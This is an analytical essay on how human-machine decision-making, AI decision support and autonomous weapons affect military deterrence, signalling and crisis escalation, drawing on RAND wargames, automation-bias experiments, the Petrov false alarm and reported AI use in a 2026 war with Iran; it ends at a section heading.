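# How shared human and machine decisions affect military crises and deterrence

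## Deterrence, crises and the ways people share decisions with machines

To deter attacks, governments have always relied on people to guess what a rival's leaders value, what they fear and how they will read a warning, while the rival makes the same guesses in return. Armed forces now also use software to sort intelligence and suggest options, and some weapons can fire without waiting for a person. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, examines what happens to deterrence when machines do some of the thinking.

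Suppose two states, A and B, both claim a strait. A destroyer from A is escorting merchant ships through it, and after a week of close passes by B's drones, the captain has set the ship's air defence to automatic. At night a drone turns and dives towards the ship. The software classifies it as an incoming missile and fires two interceptors. One destroys the drone, and the other hits a patrol aircraft behind it, killing four of B's airmen. Nobody aboard the destroyer chose to shoot at that aircraft, and A's foreign minister calls B's government to say so. B's cabinet has a radar recording, the minister's assurance, and a list of explanations ranked by its own analysis software, with "deliberate attack" at the top. By morning the cabinet must decide whether A's government ordered the firing or knowingly risked it, or whether the system malfunctioned.

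### Threats, crises and escalation

The destroyer was there to deter B by convincing it that stopping the merchant ships was not worth it. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the expected harm or the chance of failure too high. Compellence uses a threat to make an opponent do something or undo what it has done, as when B demands that A's navy leave the strait. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) traces the difference to who has to move first. A driver who parks across a road deters, because the other driver must then decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car out of the way has to compel, by making sure he will crash into it unless it moves, which is much harder.

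Either kind of threat needs credibility, the degree to which the target believes that the sender will carry out a threat or a promise. The promise is that the target will escape punishment if it complies, and Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, lists belief in this promise among the conditions for success. B must believe that the destroyer will not fire its interceptors as long as B's aircraft keep their distance, and after that night B has some reason to doubt this.

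A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first or escalating. Between nuclear powers, this stability rests largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that AI's effect on stability between nuclear rivals will fundamentally depend on this capability. Software that reliably found submarines and mobile missile launchers would give their owner a reason to fire early and the other side a reason to strike first. However, the *Introduction* (2026) to the *Texas National Security Review*'s roundtable on emerging technologies says that better data sifting could help leaders distinguish real signals from noise, and that surveillance from space could give them more time. Its overall judgement for the short to medium term is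 still pessimistic.

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one side considers significant. Thresholds exist in people's minds, so two governments can disagree about whether anyone has crossed one. Deliberate escalation is the simple case: a government means to raise the stakes and does. Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act whose effect on the opponent the actor did not foresee. During NATO's air campaign in Bosnia in 1995, planners chose cruise missiles for one target on purely practical grounds, and Serb leaders took the new weapon for a major step up. Accidental escalation follows from an act that no responsible person intended. (Schelling's "inadvertent war" is broader than the usage here, since it takes in accidents and false alarms as well.)

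The destroyer's shot is hard to classify in this scheme. No one intended to kill the airmen, which makes the shot accidental. But the captain deliberately switched the system on, knowing that B's aircraft were near, and someone ashore had approved the setting for use. Automation adds steps between a deliberate human act and an unintended result, and B's cabinet may care more about the act than the result.

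### Signals, chance and misreading

A signal is an act or statement meant to tell the opponent about one's intentions or resolve. Words alone do this poorly, because a government that would give way under pressure has every reason to say that it won't. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways of making a signal costly enough to believe. Leaders can tie their hands, for instance by making a public commitment that their voters or parliament will punish them for abandoning, so that they incur the cost only if they back down. Or they can sink costs, by mobilising troops or taking some other step that is expensive from the start. They incur these costs whatever happens, so the relative value of fighting and backing down stays the same. In Fearon's game model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this brings a higher risk of war, and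 they never bluff with either kind of signal. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tied hands to Schelling's work in the 1950s on how the United States could make distant commitments believable.

A single military act can both sink costs and tie hands, though the model treats these as separate signals. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation does both: the state pays for it whether or not it fights, and it improves the odds of winning, which makes fighting more attractive later. In a model that includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. Leaders may also not read signals as theorists suppose. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested this in a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament. Both kinds of signal raised the politicians' estimates of a state's resolve, but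 they differed considerably in how credible they found the signals. These differences followed their foreign-policy dispositions more than their military or political experience. Politicians may respond differently in a real crisis, but if experienced politicians disagree about what the same signal means, the sender cannot treat its meaning as fixed.

Some threats are so destructive that nobody believes a sane government would choose to carry them out. Schelling's answer is the threat that leaves something to chance, in which the threatener starts a process that may end in disaster and does not fully control the outcome. Saying "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" convinces nobody, but rocking the boat might persuade the other person to row. Brinkmanship means raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side backs down first. Schelling imagines a small box containing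 a roulette wheel that spins once a day and may start total war. Its owner cannot stop it until the opponent complies. For compellence the odds have to be low, because the risk begins immediately and falls on both sides. At his illustrative risk of 1 per cent a week, the chance of disaster is about 10 per cent over ten weeks and 41 per cent over a year (one minus 0.99 raised to the number of weeks). Surviving one such episode is little evidence that the next will end safely.

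All of this assumes that the other side reads the act roughly as the sender meant it. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) gives reasons to expect otherwise. People fit new information into the theories they already hold. In one laboratory experiment Jervis cites, subjects were slow to recognise playing cards with the colours reversed and sometimes took them for normal ones. Decision-makers also tend to see other states as more hostile, centralised and disciplined than they are. In the late 1880s, while Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa, their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each capital assumed that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's conduct was official policy. Jervis does not call such readings irrational, since evidence about intentions is nearly always ambiguous and nobody can interpret it without some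 prior theory. He supports his hypotheses with cases and psychological research but does not measure how often these errors occur. If the hypotheses apply to the acts of machines as they did to those of the agents in Samoa, B's cabinet will tend to conclude that A's government meant to fire.

### Where the software sits in the decision

Operational decisions are about which targets to attack, with which forces, and when, while strategic decisions are about whether to fight, escalate or come to terms. The captain's choice of setting and each shot were operational decisions, and because of them B's cabinet now has to make a strategic one. Lonergan cites an argument by Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay that AI will be most useful to armed forces in organisation, planning and logistics, and will not replace human judgement in the confusion of war. That would leave strategic decisions with people,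 at least formally.

People who formally control a decision may have little real control over it if a machine has shaped what they know. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) makes this case about the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, firmly opposes giving machines launch authority, but he considers that danger well understood and relatively easy to prohibit. He worries more about AI in the work that comes before a launch decision. American doctrine counts planning and monitoring the situation among the functions of nuclear command, and those tasks draw on ordinary intelligence systems and sensors far outside the nuclear forces. An error in one of these systems could spread to others and reach a president who does not know that AI had any part in the briefing.

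A human-machine team consists of the people and software that jointly produce a decision, regardless of who formally approves it. People and software can divide the work in several ways, usually described by the person's position relative to the "loop" of detecting, deciding and acting.

| Arrangement | Position of the person | The same event on the destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | In the loop | A decision-support system, which informs or recommends but does not itself act, labels the drone a missile; an officer decides and fires |
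| Approval | In the loop | The software selects the target and prepares the shot, and fires only if an officer consents |
| Supervision | On the loop | The software fires unless an officer stops it |
| Full delegation | Out of the loop | The software fires once the drone meets its conditions, and no one has a part after switching it on |

Delegation means giving a machine authority to act without further human approval once set conditions are met. Supervision already involves some delegation, because the machine can act unless the officer vetoes it, and the veto is only useful if the officer has time to use it. If the destroyer's crew had two seconds between the alarm and the launch, they were officially on the loop but had no practical chance to intervene. Requiring approval can also add little human control when an officer has only a few seconds to decide and no information except the screen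 that recommends firing. Delegation extends beyond ship defence. The Soviet Union, for example, built Perimeter, a partly automated system for ordering nuclear retaliation. An opponent will usually struggle to tell which arrangement was in force, just as B's radar recording would look the same in all four cases.

The type of software also affects how it fails and how well an outsider can predict it. Rule-based automation follows conditions that engineers wrote in advance. It goes wrong in situations they did not foresee, and an opponent who learns the rules can predict it exactly or exploit it. Machine-learning software derives statistical patterns from examples, so it becomes unreliable when events look unlike its data, and even its builders often have to test it to find out what it will do. Nuclear crises have been few, and the roundtable's *Introduction* warns that developers may have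 to supplement the data with simulations, which bring their own errors. A language model, an AI system trained on text, produces text that can include advice and chosen actions. It can respond to a situation that nobody listed beforehand, but rewording the request can change the answer, and it can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact.

### Three senses in which a decision can be inhuman

Objections to machine decisions in war often combine three different complaints, one of which is that the decision comes from something without human fear or interests. Deterrence works by threatening what a decision-maker could lose, such as a city or a family, and software has neither. James Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020), argues that using AI in place of human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition in strategic decisions will be fundamentally destabilising.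 Shanahan's list of what machines cannot replicate also includes causal reasoning, common sense and moral judgement. Tests can show whether a system reasons about causes, and the result may change with the next system. Whether the system has anything at stake is a separate question, and it bears most directly on threats. The absence of fear could also help. Schelling lists panic and madness, along with false alarms and mechanical failure, among the ways a war might start without anyone deciding on it. A machine cannot panic, but using one creates more opportunities for mechanical failure.

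A decision can also be inhuman because people cannot follow the reasoning behind it. Lonergan notes that even the engineers who build generative models struggle to reconstruct why a model produced a given output, and that companies keep much of the relevant detail secret. B therefore cannot tell what A's software would do next time, and A may be unable to explain its past behavior honestly. People are not fully transparent either, and Jervis observes that a government may not know how it would act in a given contingency. But a foreign minister may get a rough idea of his counterpart's reasoning by asking what he would have done in the same position, and nobody has shown that this works for a neural network.

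The remaining complaint is that some decisions come too fast for people to intervene. Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks to consider using nuclear weapons in some scenarios and only minutes in others, such as a launch on warning of an incoming attack. People who have to decide in haste fall back on mental shortcuts, and Lonergan adds that haste can undermine reassurance if punishment arrives before anyone can call it off. Speed and obscurity need not go together. A language model that advises a cabinet over several days leaves plenty of time to object, even if no one can explain how it reached its advice. Even if the destroyer's air defence had run on written rules that B's engineers could read and fully understand, the crew would still have had only two seconds to intervene.

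## How people and machines reach a military decision together

Most military decisions that involve software leave people more time than the destroyer's crew had. Officers may have hours or days to check a machine's output, though they don't always use that time. Lillis and Cohen (2026) report in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a warning circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises their reporting for CNN, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The story rests on unnamed sources, and the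 Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

### From the data to the order

The decision began with an analyst at Special Operations Command, who gave the chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases. Such a search determines which records a person sees. The analyst could question anything the chatbot returned, but would have struggled to notice a record the search had missed.

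Once the chatbot had produced its wrong conclusion about the cargo, the question changed from what the ship carried to what the United States should do about it. In targeting software the equivalent step is usually a ranked list, and much depends on where the cut-off is set. Israel's Lavender system searched databases of suspected combatants in Gaza and recommended targets, and early reports said that operators had only seconds to check each one. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say that this is probably incorrect and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the most important human judgement was the commanders' decision to accept that level, which they made before any name reached an operator and which applied to every name.

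The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report. Military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in that format. Those who read this one had little reason to suspect that a chatbot had done the analysis, so they could not allow for the chatbot's weaknesses.

The people who could order a boarding took it as given that the ship was carrying nuclear components, and on that assumption boarding it may well have been sensible. People approved every step. The operation stopped because someone returned to the question of what the ship was carrying while there was still time to recall the aircraft. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that, according to officials familiar with the government's AI systems, no single standard exists for checking the information those systems produce.

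### What is public about the war with Iran

The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran. In Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), Kahn and colleagues write that AI tools helped to synthesise intelligence, prioritise targets and build strike packages, the groups of forces assembled for an attack. They cite press reports that US Central Command relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which merges data from many sources and helps to identify targets. Before the war in Iran, twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000.

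Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools", according to Arab News. He said the tools cut tasks from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. He did not name the systems. The United States has not disclosed whether AI played any part in the strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed at least 168 people, most of them children.

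Cooper's assurance about final decisions may be accurate, but it doesn't cover how long an officer spent on each recommendation, what else the officer could consult, or how often anyone rejected one. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised the problem of verification at a hearing in Washington that September.

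### How much a reviewer can correct

Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a person reviews each one. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors misses 10, and one who catches 20 per cent misses 40. An opponent sees only that a person reviews each decision, so it cannot tell which kind of reviewer it faces.

Reviewers also make mistakes by rejecting correct advice. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and r the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If there are only two possible answers, such as friend or enemy, the team's error rate is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r.

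| Machine's error rate (e) | Errors caught (c) | Correct advice rejected (r) | Team's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 0% | 1% |
| 5% | 20% | 0% | 4% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 5.75% |
| 2% | 20% | 0% | 1.6% |

The reviewer in the third row is good at catching errors but rejects slightly too many correct recommendations, and so does worse than the machine would alone. With a machine this accurate, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of its errors improves on it only if they reject fewer than about 4.2 per cent of its correct recommendations. For a reviewer who catches 20 per cent, the limit is about 1.1 per cent.

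The last row shows what can happen when engineers improve the machine and its users relax. The machine errs less than half as often as before, yet the team makes more mistakes than the one in the first row. People do tend to relax in this way. Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier experiments, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more over-reliance errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

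### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with less checking than it deserves. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, rejecting a machine's output that one would have accepted from a person. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), using a 2022 survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with parts of the picture obscured and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds for each.

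In most rounds, participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random and came from either an "AI" or a "human analyst". The instructions described this source as either extensively tested or still in testing. Over-reliance on the AI followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants who knew more about AI were better at judging its advice.

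In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Across all the trials counted, including those where the AI's advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In trials with wrong advice, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences.

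The cadets' training may explain this, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment cannot establish it. Cadets scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds and the public 52 per cent, when guessing would have given about 50. People who can barely do a task have little reason to prefer their own answer, and a statistical adjustment may not remove the whole effect of this difference in skill. The two surveys were also three years apart, and many people became familiar with chatbots in that time. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the task did not change.

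The 8.3 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of how often officers miss errors in the field. Every participant committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas the officers who received the report on the Chinese ship had not judged the cargo themselves. The experimental advice was also wrong about half the time. Fielded software should be wrong much less often, so its users would have less practice in doubting it. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alert.

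Kahn and colleagues report almost the same rate of algorithm aversion in both groups. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would make aversion much more common than automation bias. But if the advice was right in about half of the trials, as random assignment implies, then cadets failed to switch in almost nine out of ten cases where it was right. That is hard to believe unless many of them had already given the right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer, so the gap between aversion and automation bias is probably smaller than it looks.

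The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when they believed the source was extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they believed testing was still under way. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made a negligible difference. Relying on a description of the source is sensible if the description is honest, but it also gives considerable influence to whoever writes it, much as the standard format did for the report on the Chinese ship.

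Evidence from outside the military suggests that adding a person to an AI system often fails to combine the strengths of both. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. One reason, which follows from the formula above, is that a person reviewing a very accurate machine has few errors to catch and many correct answers they could wrongly change.

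An average counts all errors equally, but a government in a crisis may prefer several missed targets to one attack on the wrong ship. The average alone therefore doesn't settle whether armed forces should keep the reviewer.

An aircraft identification is also much easier to check than a plan. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 was assigned to build courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff puts before its commander. A plan can't be checked against a known correct answer, and a reviewer who rejects one has to find another. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that small staffs with AI generate better options more quickly than large traditional ones, though it still calls for people to verify the recommendations. An article in Military Strategy Magazine is more doubtful, citing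 US Army War College trials with staff officers in which language models lacked reliable calculation, real geographical reasoning and dependable long-term memory. Reviewers can check for errors in distances or fuel, but they may not notice a poor assumption about what the enemy wants until the enemy responds.

### Whether machine advice displaces human judgement

Johnson argues that decision support is destabilising because of how people come to trust it. They are wary of information from algorithms at first, but as it proves reliable they come to trust it, even when there is evidence that it is wrong. Once a system performs well in complex wargames, he expects planners to treat its judgement as equal or superior to their own, and some to follow it as they would an authority. He stresses the danger that leaders will then act confidently in situations that call for caution.

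Johnson argues that keeping a person in the loop does not solve this, because people who share a task with a machine may put in less effort, as they often do in groups. For example, two reviewers who each independently catch 80 per cent of errors would reduce a 5 per cent error rate to 0.2 per cent, but only to 1 per cent if the second simply trusts the first. Johnson also cites US Army investigators who found that automation bias contributed to Patriot air-defence crews firing on friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

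Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that working with AI slowly erodes the intuition commanders develop through practice. They also worry about staffs that share the same models, because people who think differently can recognise things the models cannot.

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, reached less gloomy conclusions after asking technology and regional experts to work through a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They offered the group an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military options and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with that of the people around the table rather than defer to it.

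An AI assistant would slow a decision down because leaders would have to authenticate additional output and consider whether AI lay behind a rival's actions or a video that was inflaming the public. A government could lose the initiative through this delay, but the assistant might also challenge assumptions and widen the range of options. Johnson partly agrees, saying that future systems may overcome human weaknesses such as groupthink and the pull of sunk costs.

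The two accounts conflict less than they seem to because the Carnegie experts were meeting an unfamiliar assistant in a workshop, where they could question it without consequences, while Johnson is predicting what people will do after a system has been right for years. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that groups that trust an AI too much could converge on its view, especially under time pressure. One participant compared using the AI to having Henry Kissinger at the table. They add that the best-funded departments would probably build the best systems, so seemingly neutral advice in a crisis meeting might lean toward the Defense Department's assumptions.

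Neither work measures whether advice from a machine makes leaders worse at understanding an opponent, the part of Johnson's argument most relevant to deterrence. To show that such advice destabilises crises, he would also need to show that unaided leaders do better, and Jervis's examples of misperception give some reason to doubt that. The West Point results are modest evidence against the idea that soldiers will simply defer to machines. However, people can defer without knowing it. In the Chinese ship case, those preparing to board apparently thought they were relying on an ordinary intelligence report. Johnson's "fundamentally destabilising" is therefore too strong for the evidence. It seems reasonable to claim more narrowly that decision support is dangerous where a system has a good reputation, time is short and nobody can easily check its answer against something else.

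### Early warning and the Petrov case

All three conditions can hold in nuclear early warning, where satellites and radars look for incoming missiles. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Oko system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that the alert registered at the system's highest confidence level. Protocol required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report it up the chain of command immediately. He declined to report it as a confirmed attack. According to Arab News, he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles, not five. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

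Petrov used his knowledge of what an attacker would sensibly do, which was not in the satellite data. He also had good statistical grounds for doubt, because even an accurate system's alarms are usually false when the event it detects is very rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, and that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is about 1 per cent. If better software cut false alarms to 1 night in 100,000, that chance would rise to about 50 per cent.

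This would be a real improvement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) lists greater confidence in warnings among the opportunities that AI and other new technologies offer, while also listing new pathways to nuclear escalation. But half of the alarms would still be false, and an officer who had never seen a false alarm might be less likely to doubt the next one.

One case can show that a person can resist a confident warning under severe pressure, but not how often people would. Petrov told the BBC that nobody would have objected if he had passed the alert on, and that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night", which suggests that he did not expect every colleague to do the same. The case is also famous because he correctly judged the alarm to be false. A report from him might not have led to a launch, since other people would still have had to believe it and give the order.

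Doubting a machine can also be fatal. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favor of their own. If the missiles in 1983 had been real, Petrov's doubts would have used up some of the few minutes Soviet leaders had to respond.

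## Signals between sides that mix people and machines

The launches on Petrov's screen were false alarms from his own side's equipment. In a crisis, governments also have to interpret a rival's signals, such as sending a carrier to sea or calling off an exercise. A signal starts as a leader's intention, which subordinates or software turn into a visible act. The other side's sensors record the act, software classifies it, and a person decides what it shows about the leader who ordered it.

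One side can misread the other even when every observation is accurate. In a 2014 simulation of amphibious warfare, recorded in a Department of Defense document, China moved intercontinental missiles out of their garrison and into hiding to keep them safe. American intelligence reported the movement correctly, but the US side took it for a deliberate show of resolve and sent ballistic missile submarines out of port. In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Johnson gives a similar example involving allies. A promise of protection can leave an ally feeling less safe if the ally concludes that the danger is worse than it had thought.

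### What machines change

A signal sent by a machine may have no particular intention behind it. A captain who wants to warn another ship might approach to within two miles and stop, expecting the other captain to notice that he stopped. Navigation software might follow the same track because it was the shortest route, and stop because it had reached the edge of its patrol zone. The other side sees the same track in both cases and may credit the ship's government with restraint that nobody exercised. Rule-based software does have an advantage over captains, who differ in temperament, because an opponent can learn its rules.

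When a machine reads a signal, it loses information by classifying it. Signals often work because they are unusual, as when a warship turns away from a target it could easily hit. Software has to fit the unusual act into a category its engineers provided or a pattern from its training data. The minister then receives a label, and perhaps a percentage, without the detail that made the act worth noticing.

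When both sides use machines, side A's software may turn a ship for a tactical reason, side B's may label the turn an attack run and launch aircraft, and side A's may respond to the aircraft before any minister has heard about the incident. The record would look like a series of threats and responses, although no person had made a threat.

RAND notes that machines add "pathways" along which the two sides have to understand each other. The following count is simple arithmetic, not a finding of RAND's study. If governments A and B decide without machines, they need two working models, because each must predict the other. If A adds a machine, the total rises to six. Four of these are between the two sides, because B's people must predict both A's people and A's software, and each of those must predict B's people. The other two are within A, because its people must know what their software will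 do and the software must reflect what they want. If B also adds a machine, the total is twelve, with eight between the sides and four within them. In general, n decision-makers need n(n − 1) models.

The count does not measure difficulty, and a machine's "model" of a person may be only a rule about which radar tracks to treat as hostile. But the count does draw attention to the relations within each side. If A's foreign minister cannot predict what the destroyer's software will do, B has little reason to rely on her assurances about it, even if she is sincere.

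### RAND's wargame

Wong and her colleagues used a wargame to explore whether machine-speed decisions could cause escalation at the same speed. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), she describes a future in which China is the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and everyone has AI and autonomous systems.

According to a 2020 article by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the game began when China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI decision-support system. This achieved little, because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on the system. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy,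 and China only watched.

China next tried a limited blockade of Japan, and its AI sent one destroyer to close one port. This bewildered the American side, which saw no point in it, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations and used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in harbour. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was sunk. When Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine.

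Those were the first deaths. Wong says her team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but "it was a different game" after people died. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets. The fleets suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if play had continued.

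RAND also compared the risks of pairing human or machine decision-making with human or machine forces. The first two rows of the table draw on the foundation's account. The last row comes from Johnson's summary for the Modern War Institute, where he calls it perhaps the most speculative.

| Mainly making decisions | Mainly in the field | Risk of escalation | Cost of a miscalculation |
|---|---|---|---|
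| People | Machines | Lower | Lower |
| Machines | People | Very high | Higher |
| Machines | Machines | Higher | Lower, because fewer people are at risk |

The foundation places Japan and the United States in the first row and China in the second. It says the first arrangement was less escalatory but left Japan and the United States reacting while China chose when to escalate. But a single game cannot separate the effect of the arrangement from that of the country. China also opened by trying to impose its will, and it might have escalated with human staff officers too. The side where people made most of the decisions gave the first order to kill people.

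One of the main lessons RAND lists from the game is that the speed of autonomous systems can cause inadvertent escalation. The foundation's account gives more weight to two other causes. The Americans could not work out what the one-ship blockade was for, and China's players may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. These explanations are compatible but call for different remedies, since slowing the machines down would not have made the blockade easier to understand.

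An exploratory game can reveal a problem that nobody had listed beforehand, but not how likely that problem is, since different players might have taken the same scenario somewhere else. The autonomous systems in RAND's game were part of an imagined future, so the game tested people's assumptions about such machines, not the machines. An article in War on the Rocks contrasts exploratory games with analytic ones, which hold conditions constant and run many times to test a specific hypothesis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, which randomised what players knew about a rival's use of AI, is closer to an analytic game. RAND's results are best treated as hypotheses, and RAND recommended further games with other scenarios.

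### Crews as a signal

One of those hypotheses is that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, notes that Glenn Snyder compared troops abroad to a plate-glass window that an attacker has to break, and cites the Army brigade that the United States sent to West Berlin in 1961. In Fearon's terms, sending an expensive drone sinks costs, but sending a crew also ties the government's hands, because voters may not forgive a leader who ignores the crew's deaths.

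RAND also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. This is hard to reconcile with the first finding unless the two concern different judgements. An ally might judge commitment by the number of ships on station, while an attacker might consider what would happen if it sank one.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether people respond differently when a drone is shot down than when a crewed aircraft is. He recruited 28 people with military experience, half of whom had worked in air defence or drone operations, and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response for a senior commander after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned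 that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, but all three of the other teams did. If three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance of exactly this split would have been 1 in 35. Seven games are still very few, and Lin-Greenberg relies more on what the players said. The drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." But the drone teams also worried more than he had expected about looking weak, and proposed measures such as fighter escorts, a higher state of alert and a show of force. Players on the other teams spoke of duty to the dead, and two of the three teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

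Everyone aboard the crewed aircraft died in the games, so the results could not separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of losing one. Lin-Greenberg partly solved this with a survey experiment on 158 US officers, which varied whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. On average, officers chose a milder response to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when its pilot survived.

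Real incidents also suggest that states respond less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's downing of a drone in October 2015, but when Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the following month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States retaliated with a cyberattack. These comparisons are less controlled than the games because the incidents differed in more than whether the aircraft had a crew.

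The games had only American players and no live opponent, and military planners may weigh public opinion less than elected leaders do. The drones were also remotely piloted, so the results show how people respond to losing a machine but are little evidence about machines that decide for themselves.

Restraint after a loss may also encourage attacks. Lin-Greenberg reports another wargame in which players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected no retaliation. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may make leaders more willing to use force because it seems less risky. In a talk reported in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg expected drones to bring more frequent but generally less intense confrontations. If, for example, 60 per cent of attacks on crewed aircraft led to strikes but only 10 per cent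 of attacks on drones did, switching to drones would reduce the number of strikes only if attacks became less than six times as common.

RAND's game also suggests that restraint can end after repeated losses. Japan and the United States sank the Chinese submarine only after losing an uncrewed cargo ship and then uncrewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg allows for this, expecting stronger responses when repeated losses start to damage a state's ability to operate.

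### Autonomy settings as a signal

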